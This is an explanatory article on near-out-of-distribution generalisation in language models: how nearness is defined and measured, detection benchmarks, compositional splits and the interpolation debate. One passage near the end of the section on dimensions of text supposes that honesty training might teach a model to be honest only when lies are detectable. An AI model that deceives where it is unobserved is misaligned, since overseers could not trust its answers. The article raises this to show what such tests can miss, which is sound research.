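# Near-out-of-distribution generalisation in language models: what counts as near, how it is tested, and what the results show

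## What near-out-of-distribution data is and where the term comes from

Near-out-of-distribution (near-OOD) data shares some of the structure of a model's training data but differs from it in at least one respect. Suppose a small language model is trained on written commands, each paired with the movement it calls for, and the training set includes "push the box" and "pull the cart" but not "push the cart". The command "push the cart" is near-OOD because the model has seen the verb, the noun and the word order, but not this verb with this noun. If the model has learned how a verb combines with its object, it will produce the right movement, but if it falls back on the most similar training command, it may pull the cart or push the box. The same command in Finnish would be far-OOD because it shares almost nothing with the training examples, and a failure on it would reveal little about whether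 the model has learned to combine verbs and objects.

Researchers now use near-OOD tests mostly to find out whether a language model has learned a rule or answers by matching inputs to similar training examples. The term comes from the older and narrower problem of detecting inputs on which a classifier is unreliable, and some of the confusion about how it is used today comes from that origin.

### Basic definitions

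A training distribution is the population of examples that a model's training set comes from. An in-distribution (ID) test uses new examples from the same population, collected in the same way. For decades, language processing researchers usually tested models this way, splitting their data at random, training on one part and testing on the other (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*). By 2019 models had reached human scores on many such tests, but researchers kept finding that models with excellent scores failed when the topic, genre or phrasing changed.

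Out-of-distribution (OOD) data comes from a different distribution than the training data. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing*, write this condition as P_train ≠ P_test. The condition is very weak, since two batches of film reviews gathered a month apart would satisfy it, and so would texts in two different languages. Their survey also offers a stricter criterion, which counts data as OOD only if the shift significantly lowers a classifier's performance. This criterion is too strict, because no data would count as OOD for a model that handled every shift perfectly. A test of generalisation therefore needs a definition of OOD that doesn't depend on the model's score.

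Shifts also differ in kind. An input x and its correct answer y have a joint distribution p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x). In a covariate shift, p(x) changes, so the inputs look different, but each keeps the same correct answer. "Push the cart" is an example. In what Hupkes and colleagues call a label shift, p(y|x) changes, so an old input needs a new answer, as if "push" came to mean "pull" after training. They also list a "full" shift, in which both change, and an "assumed" shift, which researchers presume without demonstrating it. The kind of shift is one of five axes on which they sorted 619 experiments from 449 papers. The others are the motive for the test, the type of generalisation (for instance, to new combinations of known parts, or to new tasks, languages or domains), the source of the shift (natural or artificial), and the stage of the modelling process at which it occurs. All five axes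 are lists of categories, so none measures how large a shift is.

Researchers who work on detecting OOD inputs classify shifts differently. In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) distinguish semantic shift, where inputs belong to classes absent from the training labels, from background shift, where the source or writing style changes but the classes stay the same.

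### Near and far in image recognition

OOD detection is the task of recognising that an input is out of distribution, regardless of how the model would answer it. An image classifier with ten labels assigns one of them to any input, often with high confidence. In a hospital, it would be better to pass an unfamiliar scan to a doctor than to label it. A detector scores how unfamiliar each input is, and the system rejects inputs that score above a threshold.

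*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) credits the distinction between near and far to *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel and colleagues, 2020). The wording is slightly older. *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2019) used the phrase "near-distribution outliers", and six months later *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019) used "far-from-distribution" examples. Sastry and Oore called the far case surprisingly hard. For example, generative models trained on photographs of dogs and trucks were assigning higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to other photographs of dogs and trucks.

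Winkens and colleagues described "near OOD" and "far OOD" as two regions of one scale. In the near region, the new data are meaningfully similar to the training data, and in the far region they are unrelated. They argued that the near region matters more in practice, because a diagnostic system will often have to handle patients with unusual combinations of diseases but will seldom receive the output of a completely broken sensor. In their main illustration, they trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dog, cat and truck, then tried to detect each class of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. Leopards were near, because the network had been trained on dogs and cats, while oak trees and oranges were far. A single average score for the two datasets would have hidden this variation. They proposed grading each new class by how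 readily classifiers confuse it with the training classes.

Fort and colleagues reversed the pair, using CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the near-OOD data, with house numbers as the far case. Their results, like most in this field, are AUROC values (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen OOD item as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen ID item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Earlier methods had reached nearly 0.99 on the house numbers but only about 0.85 on CIFAR-10. Fort and colleagues raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 0.96 with a large vision model pretrained on a much bigger image collection. They also tried the task by eye and scored roughly 0.96.

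### The recipe for text

Researchers usually make near-OOD text data by training on some classes of a labelled dataset and treating the rest as unseen. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) define far-OOD text as text from another domain, and near-OOD text as text from the same domain but different classes. They drew their near-OOD data from CLINC150, a collection of short user requests sorted into 150 intents. They made half of the banking intents ID and half OOD, and did the same with the travel intents. "I would like to make a transfer" might then be familiar and "What is in my bank accounts?" unfamiliar, although both are banking requests. For the far-OOD case, they paired posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions, with film reviews, questions and other unrelated text.

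Liu and colleagues tested models from LLaMA, a family of openly available language models from 2023. Newer models have long since overtaken these, so the results don't measure present ability. They ran each text through the model, took the internal representation of its last token, and scored the text by how far that representation was from the nearest cluster of ID examples. Without any fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model separated the far-OOD text almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. On the near-OOD intents, its AUROC was 0.896 for banking and 0.895 for travel. Even so, when the threshold was set so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar requests, it also accepted 57% of the unfamiliar banking requests and 68% of the unfamiliar travel ones. The 65-billion-parameter model had higher AUROCs, 0.951 for banking and 0.959 for travel.

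Near texts were harder to detect than far ones in that comparison, but the order depends on the detector. When Liu and colleagues instead scored texts by the model's confidence in its answer, the same small LLaMA fell to 0.441 on the far task (20 Newsgroups), which is worse than guessing, and scored 0.720 on the near task (banking).

*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) scores each text with the ratio S(x) = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x), the probability the pretrained model assigns to the text divided by the probability it assigns after fine-tuning on the ID data. Fine-tuning raises the probability of text like the ID data, so a high ratio marks a text as OOD. The ratio is needed because language models also assign higher probability to short texts. On one far-OOD pair where the OOD texts were shorter, raw probability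 alone gave an AUROC of 0.008, an almost perfectly inverted ranking. With the ratio, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 1.000 on three far-OOD pairs. On near-OOD data, it scored 0.994 and 0.993 on two datasets of spoken-style commands, and 0.917 on CLINC150.

"Near" data is not always difficult to detect, and in the benchmark of Baran and colleagues it was not the most difficult. They used human intuition to sort test sets for a classifier trained on seven categories of news headline. Headlines from other categories and tweets on similar topics counted as near, reviews of films and restaurants as far, and text in other languages as "distinct". Their best detector scored 0.801 on the unseen headline categories, between 0.964 and 0.998 on the reviews, and 0.996 on the other languages, which is the expected order. They also made nonsense headlines by shuffling words from within each familiar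 category. A human reader would reject these at a glance, but the same detector scored only 0.676 on them.

### No agreed boundary

No agreed threshold separates near from far. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) sets its own at a magnitude of 6.5 on the confusion scale of Winkens and colleagues, and adds a third class, "near & far", for pairs of datasets that straddle the line. Yang and colleagues, in their survey of language processing, report a consensus that the field lacks even a standard definition of OOD examples.

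The verbal definitions conflict as well. Zhang and colleagues define near-OOD data as having only a semantic shift, meaning that the classes are new but the style is the same. *FlowCon* (2024), a paper on image detection, uses almost the opposite definition, counting CIFAR-10 as near-OOD for a CIFAR-100 model because the images change in appearance but not in meaning. It describes the reverse case, CIFAR-100 images given to a CIFAR-10 model, as a mixture of near- and far-OOD. Fort and colleagues had treated each dataset as near-OOD for the other, assuming that the two share no classes.

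A newer term, "adjacent", covers cases closer than near. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, made adjacent OOD sets by holding out a random quarter of the classes in one image dataset. With photographs of facial expressions, the same person can then appear happy in the training data and angry in the test data. They also proved that some detectors must fail on such data. Suppose an input has two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and the training task depends only on x₁. A representation z that retains only what the task requires contains no information about x₂, so I(x₂; z) = 0. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs differ only in x₂, no detector that uses z can tell them apart. A network trained to distinguish photographs without labels can do so while encoding little about expressions, and one such network scored 0.520 on the faces, against 0.708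 for an ordinary classifier trained with the expression labels. Liu and colleagues had used nearly the same construction on banking requests two years earlier and called it near-OOD.

Current work on language models mostly keeps Zhang and colleagues' definition. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) try to detect whether a request falls within a specialised agent's remit, and they call a text near-OOD if it shares the style of the familiar texts but differs in meaning. When they reran the ratio method with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, it scored about 0.97 on the two command datasets but only 0.73 to 0.82 on AGNews, a set of news stories in four sections, although all of these count as near-OOD. Part of the problem was that some stories labelled OOD had content that was in distribution by any ordinary reading. With their own detector,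 they found that the science and technology stories most confidently accepted as familiar by a system trained on business news were mostly reports of technology companies' earnings. In the other direction, the business stories that passed as technology described software releases and network upgrades.

### From detection to generalisation

OOD detection requires a system to notice that an input is unfamiliar, while OOD generalisation requires it to answer the input correctly. A model might flag "push the cart" as new and then pull the cart, or it might push the cart without registering anything unusual. A detection AUROC of 0.9 on banking requests therefore does not show whether the model would have handled those requests well.

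The class-splitting recipe suits detection because a classifier's only correct response to an input from a class outside its list is to reject it. But a language model that writes free text could reply sensibly to "What is in my bank accounts?" even if that intent did not appear in training. Zhang and colleagues give an example of failure, in which they asked MetaMath, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics problems, whether there are nuclear power plants in the United States. The model worked out what share of the fifty states has such plants and gave its final answer as 30. A detector could have flagged the question, while a model that generalised would have answered yes.

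For generalisation, a near-OOD item is useful when the intended rule still applies to it, so that the right answer is known and the change lies in the input. Such items can expose a shortcut, a simpler rule that agrees with the intended one on the training data but gives different answers elsewhere. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes reading-comprehension models that, when a question asks for a date and the passage contains only one, return that date without working out what the question is about. A passage with two dates might reveal this shortcut, while more passages with one date would not. The survey also cites a dataset of sentence pairs in which 60% of the sentences that follow logically from their partner have seven tokens or fewer, so a classifier can get some answers right from length alone.

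A correct answer on a near-OOD item does not by itself show that the model has learned the rule. The model may have interpolated, meaning that it combined what it learned from training examples that resemble or surround the new one. Researchers disagree about whether interpolation should count against a model.

### Which training distribution?

All these definitions depend on a model having a single training distribution. A small classifier has one, but a modern language model has at least two, and a prompt can act as a third.

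A language model is first pretrained on a very large body of general text. Developers then usually fine-tune it on narrower material. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The data the model learns from in RL therefore depends partly on what it already tends to write, and changes as training goes on. A user can also put worked examples in the prompt. The model may pick up the pattern from them without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning (ICL), and those few examples then serve as the training set.

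"Push the cart" can be new relative to one training set and familiar relative to another. If a team fine-tunes a pretrained model on commands and leaves out that one, it is near-OOD for the fine-tuning data, but the pretraining text almost certainly contained the phrase many times. Likewise, the question about power plants that MetaMath failed on was far from its mathematics problems but ordinary for the Llama 2 model it was built on. The same problem may affect the image results. The vision model with which Fort and colleagues reached 0.96 had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, whose roughly 21,000 categories very probably included cars, dogs and ships.

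Hupkes and colleagues account for this in their taxonomy by recording where a shift occurs: between training and test data in a model with a single stage of training, between fine-tuning and test data, between pretraining data and later training data, or between pretraining data and a test that follows directly. Zhang and colleagues write that the move to fine-tuning pretrained models makes it necessary to re-examine what "in-distribution" means, and Yang and colleagues treat the redefinition of OOD for large language models as a separate topic in their survey. In 2026, Shaheen and Mendelson still describe the boundary as blurry because the pretraining text is so broad. If a model was pretrained on much of the web, it may be impossible to say with confidence that any ordinary English sentence is new to it, but one can usually say that the sentence, or the combination of ideas in it, was missing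 from a particular fine-tuning set or prompt. A claim that an item is near-OOD therefore needs to specify which distribution it refers to.

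## How nearness to the training data is defined and measured

How far a test item lies from the training distribution depends on the measure. For example, "shove the trolley" shares only one word with "push the cart" but calls for the same movement, while "pull the cart" shares two words with it and calls for the opposite movement. Researchers have measured nearness in four main ways: counting shared words, comparing a model's internal representations, looking for new combinations of known parts, and checking whether an item lies within the range of values covered by the training data.

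### Word overlap

The simplest measure divides each text into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, and compares the two sets. The Jaccard similarity of sets A and B is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the number of n-grams that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. "Push the cart" and "pull the cart" contain four different words between them and share two, so J = 0.5 for single words. They share one of three two-word runs, so J = 0.33, and they have no three-word run in common, so J = 0.

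In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) used this measure to support a division they had first made by intuition. They fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarisation model, on XSum, a collection of BBC news articles with short summaries, and tested it on five other collections. They called news from other publishers near-OOD, and dialogues and forum posts far-OOD. For each collection, they averaged the Jaccard similarity with the XSum training data over runs of one, two, three and four words. The two news collections scored 6.2% and 5.3%, and the other three scored 2.8% or less.

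These figures rank the collections sensibly but mean little on their own, since unused articles from XSum itself scored only 7.3%. Jaccard similarity also depends on the size of the sets. A short text compared with a huge collection will score close to zero even if the collection contains every word of the text.

Word overlap can mislead in both directions. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have a similarity of 1 on single words, and still 0.6 on two-word runs. "Push the cart" and "shove the trolley" score only 0.2 on single words. But overlap can sometimes show that a domain label is misleading. Ren and colleagues also trained an English-French translation model and treated a set of legal texts as OOD. None of their main detection methods could tell these texts from familiar ones, with AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.51. The legal texts had a higher single-word overlap with the training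 data (48.8%) than held-out sentences from the training source did (45.4%), so their vocabulary was familiar even though they were labelled as a different domain.

### Distance in a model's representation

A language model converts text into vectors, or lists of numbers, and texts with similar content tend to get similar vectors even when their wording differs. Such a vector is called an embedding. The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity:

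cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two text embeddings equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers use it to measure how far test questions lie from fine-tuning examples and to search training corpora for near-copies of test questions.

Cosine similarity gives every direction the same weight. If the training texts vary a great deal in one direction and hardly at all in another, a small step in the second direction is more unusual than a large step in the first. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. In the form that Ren and colleagues use, it is

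MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where z is the embedding of the new text, μ is the average of the training embeddings, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how widely they spread in each direction. Suppose an embedding had just two uncorrelated numbers, with a variance of 4 on the first and 0.25 on the second. A text 2 units from the average on the first number would have a distance of 2²/4 = 1, while a text 2 units away on the second would have a distance of 2²/0.25 = 16.

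With PEGASUS, this distance separated dialogues from XSum articles very well but separated other news from XSum poorly. Ren and colleagues improved it by subtracting each text's distance to a large sample of general web text. The result, which they call the relative Mahalanobis distance, is negative when a text is closer to the training data than to general web text.

The third measure they tried was perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict. For an output of T tokens y₁ … y_T written in response to an input x, it is

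PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x) )

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's average uncertainty per token equals that of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Ren and colleagues calculated perplexity for the summaries that PEGASUS generated. The table compares the measures, and its last three columns give the AUROC for distinguishing each collection from XSum, where 0.5 is chance.

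| Collection | Content | Word overlap with XSum | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | news | 6.2% | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.424 |
| Newsroom | news | 5.3% | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.665 |
| Reddit TIFU | informal stories | 2.8% | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.909 |
| ForumSum | forum discussions | 2.7% | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.800 |
| SAMSum | chat dialogues | 1.2% | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.851 |

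Perplexity did worse than chance at distinguishing CNN/DailyMail articles from BBC articles, because the model tended to be more certain about its summaries of the CNN/DailyMail articles. A text can be easy to predict for reasons unrelated to whether it was in the training data. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, for example, short length made raw probability misleading.

A score that detects out-of-distribution text well doesn't necessarily measure how far that text is from the training data. Ren and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell XSum embeddings from web text, and it recognised CNN/DailyMail articles as out-of-distribution almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. But its scores for news and dialogue overlapped heavily, so they didn't show which was nearer to XSum. The relative Mahalanobis distance had a lower AUROC on the CNN/DailyMail articles, but its scores for the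 news collections fell between those for XSum and the dialogues.

Embedding distances depend on what information the embedding retains. Yang, Yu and Desell proved the same limit for detectors on adjacent data. An embedding that mainly captures topic may place "push the cart" next to "pull the cart". A text that is near by these measures may also still be hard for the model. For example, PEGASUS was given a CNN/DailyMail story about a man who fled from police into a creek, and its summary was "All images are copyrighted."

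### New combinations of known parts

Word overlap and embeddings compare finished texts. If researchers generate the data themselves, they can instead compare how the texts were put together. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) does this for Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), a set of 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. The model has to translate each question into a formal database query. A program built each question by applying rules from a list of 443 and recorded which rules it used and how it combined them.

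Keysers and colleagues call the individual rules atoms and their combinations compounds. They wanted a test in which the parts are as common as they were in training but the combinations are as different as possible. To measure both, they used the formula

D = 1 − Σₖ pₖᵃ qₖ¹⁻ᵃ

where pₖ is the share of the training set that item k makes up and qₖ is its share of the test set. D is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. For parts they set a = 0.5, and for combinations a = 0.1.

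Suppose a model trains on "push box" and "pull cart" in equal numbers, and the test consists of "push cart" and "pull box" in equal numbers. Each of the four words makes up a quarter of each set, so the sum for parts is 4 × 0.25^0.5 × 0.25^0.5 = 1, and the part divergence is 0. No pair occurs in both sets, so every term in the sum for combinations is 0, and the compound divergence is 1.

If the test set is instead spread evenly over all four pairs, each of the two familiar pairs makes up half of the training set and a quarter of the test set. The sum is 2 × 0.5^0.1 × 0.25^0.9 ≈ 0.54, so the compound divergence is about 0.46. If the two sets are swapped, so that the model trains on all four pairs and is tested on only two, the divergence falls to 0.07. This asymmetry comes from the low value of a. Raising a training share to the power of 0.1 brings it close to 1 unless it is tiny, so the measure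 depends mainly on whether a combination occurred in training, and much less on how often.

In CFQ, large combinations contain smaller ones, so Keysers and colleagues gave less weight to any combination that nearly always appears inside the same larger one. They then searched for data splits with the highest compound divergence while keeping part divergence at or below 0.02. The resulting splits had compound divergences of about 0.7.

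Three kinds of neural network, trained from scratch, translated 97% to 99% of questions correctly on random splits but only 15% to 19% on the high-divergence splits. Across many splits, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, and differences in length between training and test examples for only 11% to 22%. The most common error was to leave out part of the question, such as "executive produced" in a question about someone who "executive produced and edited" several films. *-CFQ* (2020), a follow-up study, reports that accuracy also fell as compound divergence rose for architectures designed to handle new combinations.

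Later systems have surpassed these results. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) lists later scores on the same splits of 35% to 50% for fine-tuned versions of T5, a family of pretrained models, and 90.9% for a specialised parser. The paper's own method reached 95.0% with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, without fine-tuning. Codex first breaks a question into simpler ones. The method then selects between 4 and 35 worked examples that cover the pieces, and Codex answers the simpler questions in sequence before the full one.

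Codex's pretraining data may have included CFQ questions. Drozdov and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because Codex did worse when they gave it worked examples without breaking the question down. That argument is not very strong, since Codex still answered 80.8% of a 500-question sample correctly this way. They also note that their method makes the model translate intermediate questions that could not have been in its training data, which is better evidence against memorisation. In any case, the compound divergence of the splits was the same for Codex as for the networks of 2019. Compound divergence is calculated from one training set and one test set, so it can't be used to predict how hard the test will be for a model that has also learned from other data.

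According to *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026), researchers still commonly run tests of this kind on large models by putting the training examples in the prompt. The paper criticises these tests for assessing only the model's outputs, and instead asks models to generate the underlying rules.

### When the number misleads

In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) report a result that goes against the original finding on compound divergence. They used SCAN, a dataset that pairs short commands such as "look opposite left twice" with sequences of actions. They trained small models on data in which the verb "jump" appeared only by itself, then tested them on longer commands containing it. They kept the test fixed and the size of the training set roughly constant, but added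 up to 90 invented verbs that behaved like ordinary ones. They did the same with two kinds of sentence structure. In all three cases, accuracy rose from almost zero to between 60% and 90%, and compound divergence rose with it (correlations of about 0.9).

The toy example shows how this can happen. The test set of all four pairs has a compound divergence of 0.46 from the training set. If we add eight pairs of entirely new words to the training set, such as "lift sofa" and "drag crate", so that each of the ten pairs makes up a tenth of it, the divergence rises to 0.54. Yet "push cart" is no more unfamiliar than before, and the model has seen more evidence of how verbs combine with nouns. Moisio and colleagues conclude that compound divergence is too vague to serve as a general measure. Their experiment doesn't overturn the CFQ results, because Keysers and colleagues varied which combinations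 were missing while holding the parts nearly constant, whereas the added verbs changed the distribution of parts too. But it does show that compound divergence alone isn't enough to compare two training sets.

A combination of operations can also be new without requiring a new ability from the model. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small models to apply sequences of simple operations to strings of letters. One operation kept only the vowels, and another returned the most frequent letter. Applied to "banana", these two give "a" in either order. Applied to "class", they give "a" if the vowel operation comes first. In the other order they give nothing, because the most frequent letter is "s". A model that has learned one order can therefore get many strings right in the other order without working out how the operations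 combine. Pruthi and colleagues argue that a test sequence is truly OOD only if it computes a function that no training sequence computes.

Pruthi and colleagues measured nearness as the share of test sequences that were equivalent to at least one training sequence. They ran each pair of sequences on 1,000 random strings and counted the two as equivalent if their outputs matched on at least 1% of the strings. Models that had learned to give only the final answer scored 70% when every test sequence had an equivalent in training, and 4% when none did. The result depends heavily on the threshold. When the researchers raised it to 95%, the same kind of model scored 84% on test sequences that counted as having no equivalent, because many weaker matches remained in training.

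A 1% threshold is very strict, since it also removes sequences that hardly ever agree. Another of their experiments avoids this problem by replacing the string operations with random one-to-one letter substitutions, for which they found no two sequences that computed the same function. Models that gave only final answers then scored exactly zero on new sequences, while models that had learned to write out each step were almost perfect.

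Pruthi and colleagues also measured whether operations turn up in unfamiliar positions. For sequences of k operations, their position shift is

D_pos = (1/k) Σⱼ D_KL( P_test(Tⱼ) ‖ P_train(Tⱼ) )

where Tⱼ is the operation in position j. The Kullback-Leibler divergence D_KL is 0 when each operation is as common in that position in the test as in training, and it becomes infinite if the test puts an operation somewhere it never appeared. As this shift grew, accuracy fell steadily, even for the models that wrote out their steps.

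Pruthi and colleagues found a similar effect of equivalence in a larger pretrained model, Llama 3 8B, which they fine-tuned to predict the output of short programs. Accuracy improved substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs that did the same job as the test programs, and barely improved otherwise. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this. However, these programs also differed in length and structure, and the researchers do not claim that equivalence was the only cause.

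### Position relative to what training covered

A new combination is only one way a test item can fall outside the training data. In *Broadening the training set for alignment*, Seth Herd (2026) describes several others using a map that he and his colleagues used when building neural network models of the brain. On this map, the training data is an island, and test items can be on the island, in a lake, in a bay or out at sea.

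Herd's example is a network that learns to recognise forks from pictures. Randomly held-out pictures of the same forks from new angles are in distribution, and a new fork of a similar design is near the edge of the island. If all the training forks have three or five tines, a fork with four is in a lake, because the training data includes forks with fewer and more tines but none with four. If the training forks have between three and five tines, a fork with two or six is in a bay, because its number of tines is out of range but its material, shape and lighting are ordinary. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is far out at sea.

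Inputs near the training data can be hard to use as tests because their correct labels may be uncertain. People might disagree, for example, about whether a six-tined object is a fork, and an answer marked wrong would then be weak evidence about what the model has learned.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives exact definitions for similar cases in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024). He treats each example as a point in space and considers weighted sums of the training points, x = Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ, with weights that add up to 1. A new point is a case of interpolation if such a sum can produce it with weights between 0 and 1, extrapolation if it requires some weights outside that range, and hyperpolation if no weights can produce it. These terms describe where a point lies, whereas a claim that a model interpolates is about how it arrives at its answer.

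Suppose a robot has learned to push boxes weighing 1 kg and 3 kg on level ground. Its training points, written as (weight, slope), are (1, 0) and (3, 0). A 2 kg box on level ground is interpolation, because (2, 0) = 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (3, 0). A 5 kg box on level ground is extrapolation, because (5, 0) = −1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (3, 0). A 2 kg box on a 10-degree slope is hyperpolation, because every combination of the training points has a slope of 0. Herd's map has no separate place for hyperpolation. If all the training forks were metal, a wooden fork would differ from them in a property that never varied, unlike a fork with one tine too many.

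Ord shows that the data can sometimes help with hyperpolation. Because 400 is 20², the curve cos(√(x² + 400)) is a slice through a circular ripple, cos(√(x² + y²)), along the line y = 20. The whole ripple has a simpler formula than the slice, so a person who saw only the slice could reasonably guess the rest. When the larger pattern is not simpler than the part in the data, many continuations fit equally well, and the choice among them has to come from prior knowledge.

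In a pretrained language model, such knowledge may come from pretraining, so a feature that never varied in the fine-tuning data may have varied a great deal in the pretraining data. Ord makes a similar point about systems that turn a photograph into a video. A single photograph contains no variation in time, so extending it in time is hyperpolation from the photograph. But the systems learned from many images paired with the frames that followed, and relative to those pairs they are probably mostly interpolating and extrapolating.

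Ord's definitions are hard to apply directly to embeddings. A set of m points spans at most m − 1 dimensions. If a fine-tuning set has 256 examples and each embedding has 4,096 numbers, the examples span at most 255 of the 4,096 dimensions, so almost all new texts, even ordinary ones, will count as hyperpolation. Ord suggests extending the definitions to curved surfaces within the larger space, since real data usually lies close to such a surface, but applying them would still require finding it.

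### Whether text has dimensions at all

A commenter under Herd's post raised a more basic objection, that it is unclear what it would mean to broaden a text training set along "the relevant dimensions". Tines and viewing angles have an obvious order, but text is a sequence of tokens with no natural order of meaning, and the individual dimensions of an embedding have no fixed interpretation. The commenter considered perplexity circular because it defines unfamiliar inputs as those that are unfamiliar to the model. The commenter added that the space is so large that covering even slightly more of it would make the training examples extremely sparse.

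Herd largely conceded the point, replying that nobody knows how to describe the space of meanings in which language models learn. He thinks it includes abstract dimensions such as honesty and following instructions, and that which ones a model uses depends on its training in complicated ways.

Structural definitions of nearness avoid circularity because they can be checked without using the model. Anyone with the training data can check whether it included "push cart", whether slope ever varied in it, or whether two sequences of operations compute the same function. A researcher who defines nearness this way can discover that a model fails on items with low perplexity or succeeds on items with high perplexity, which would be impossible if perplexity were the only measure of nearness.

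They also partly address the concern about coverage. A hundred verbs and a hundred nouns make 10,000 pairs, but a model that has learned how verbs combine with nouns shouldn't need to see most of them. A test of new combinations is meant to check whether a model can manage after seeing only a small share of the pairs.

Structural definitions help much less with the problem of dimensions. They work because whoever wrote the rules that generated the data also chose its dimensions. Nobody has specified the dimensions of ordinary text, and even in generated data the model may divide things up differently from the researcher, as the equivalent string operations show. In an example from Herd that matters for safety, training a model to be honest might teach it honesty in general, or only honesty when a lie could be detected. If a lie would have been detectable in every training example, then detectability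 never varied, and answering a question that nobody could check would require hyperpolation. Such a question might still look close to the training data by word overlap and embedding distance, and a researcher who had not thought of detectability as a dimension would have no reason to test it.

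## What passing a near-OOD test can prove in principle

Suppose a model trained on "push the box" and "pull the cart" makes the right movement for "push the cart" and for several hundred other verb-noun pairs missing from its training set. This result is consistent with the model having learned how verbs combine with nouns. But the model may only have interpolated between familiar commands, and many rules besides the intended one would give the same few hundred answers.

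### Inside and outside the convex hull

In the strict geometrical sense that Ord uses, interpolation means that the new point is a weighted average of the training points. All such averages form the convex hull of the training data. For three points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the triangle with those corners, and for more points it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that new points in more than about 100 dimensions almost never fall inside the hull. They start from a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about N points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that one more point falls inside the hull approaches 1 if N is above the following threshold, and 0 if N is below it:

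2^(d/2) / d

The theorem concerns the limit of large d, but as a rough guide, the threshold is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions and a number of points more than 600 digits long for a 4,096-dimensional embedding.

This is because a point inside the hull can't exceed the training data in any direction, and a high-dimensional space has a great many directions. Even a much weaker condition, that each feature of a new item lies between the smallest and largest values seen in training, is hard to meet. With N training examples, a single feature meets it with probability (N − 1)/(N + 1), which is 99.8% for 1,000 examples. If the features are independent, all 4,096 meet it only about 0.03% of the time.

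Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. They ran CIFAR photographs through a pretrained image classifier, which represented each one as 512 numbers, and kept a random selection of those numbers. With 10 numbers, 92% of the test images fell inside the hull of the 50,000 training images. With 20 numbers, 21% did, and with 30 almost none. Since image classifiers do well on such test sets, they conclude that being outside the hull is a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that high-dimensional data requires extrapolation even when training and test data come from the same distribution.

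In this sense, "it only interpolates" is false of nearly every model on nearly every test, including ordinary ID tests. Some researchers still use the strict definition. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) predicts that language models will fail catastrophically on tasks outside the hull of their training examples. The claim is at least testable for a physical system with three or four adjustable parameters. But the paper also applies it to a language model's embedding space, where it would rule out success on most ordinary questions.

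### What critics mean by interpolation

Critics of language models usually mean something looser by "interpolation". François Chollet, an AI researcher, wrote that the models "work via memorization and interpolation" (quoted in Willison, 2024). In *Future of AI*, a chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, he specifies interpolation on a manifold, the kind of curved surface Ord suggested extending his definitions to. On this account, a network learns the shape of the surface and produces new answers by blending what it learned from neighbouring points along it.

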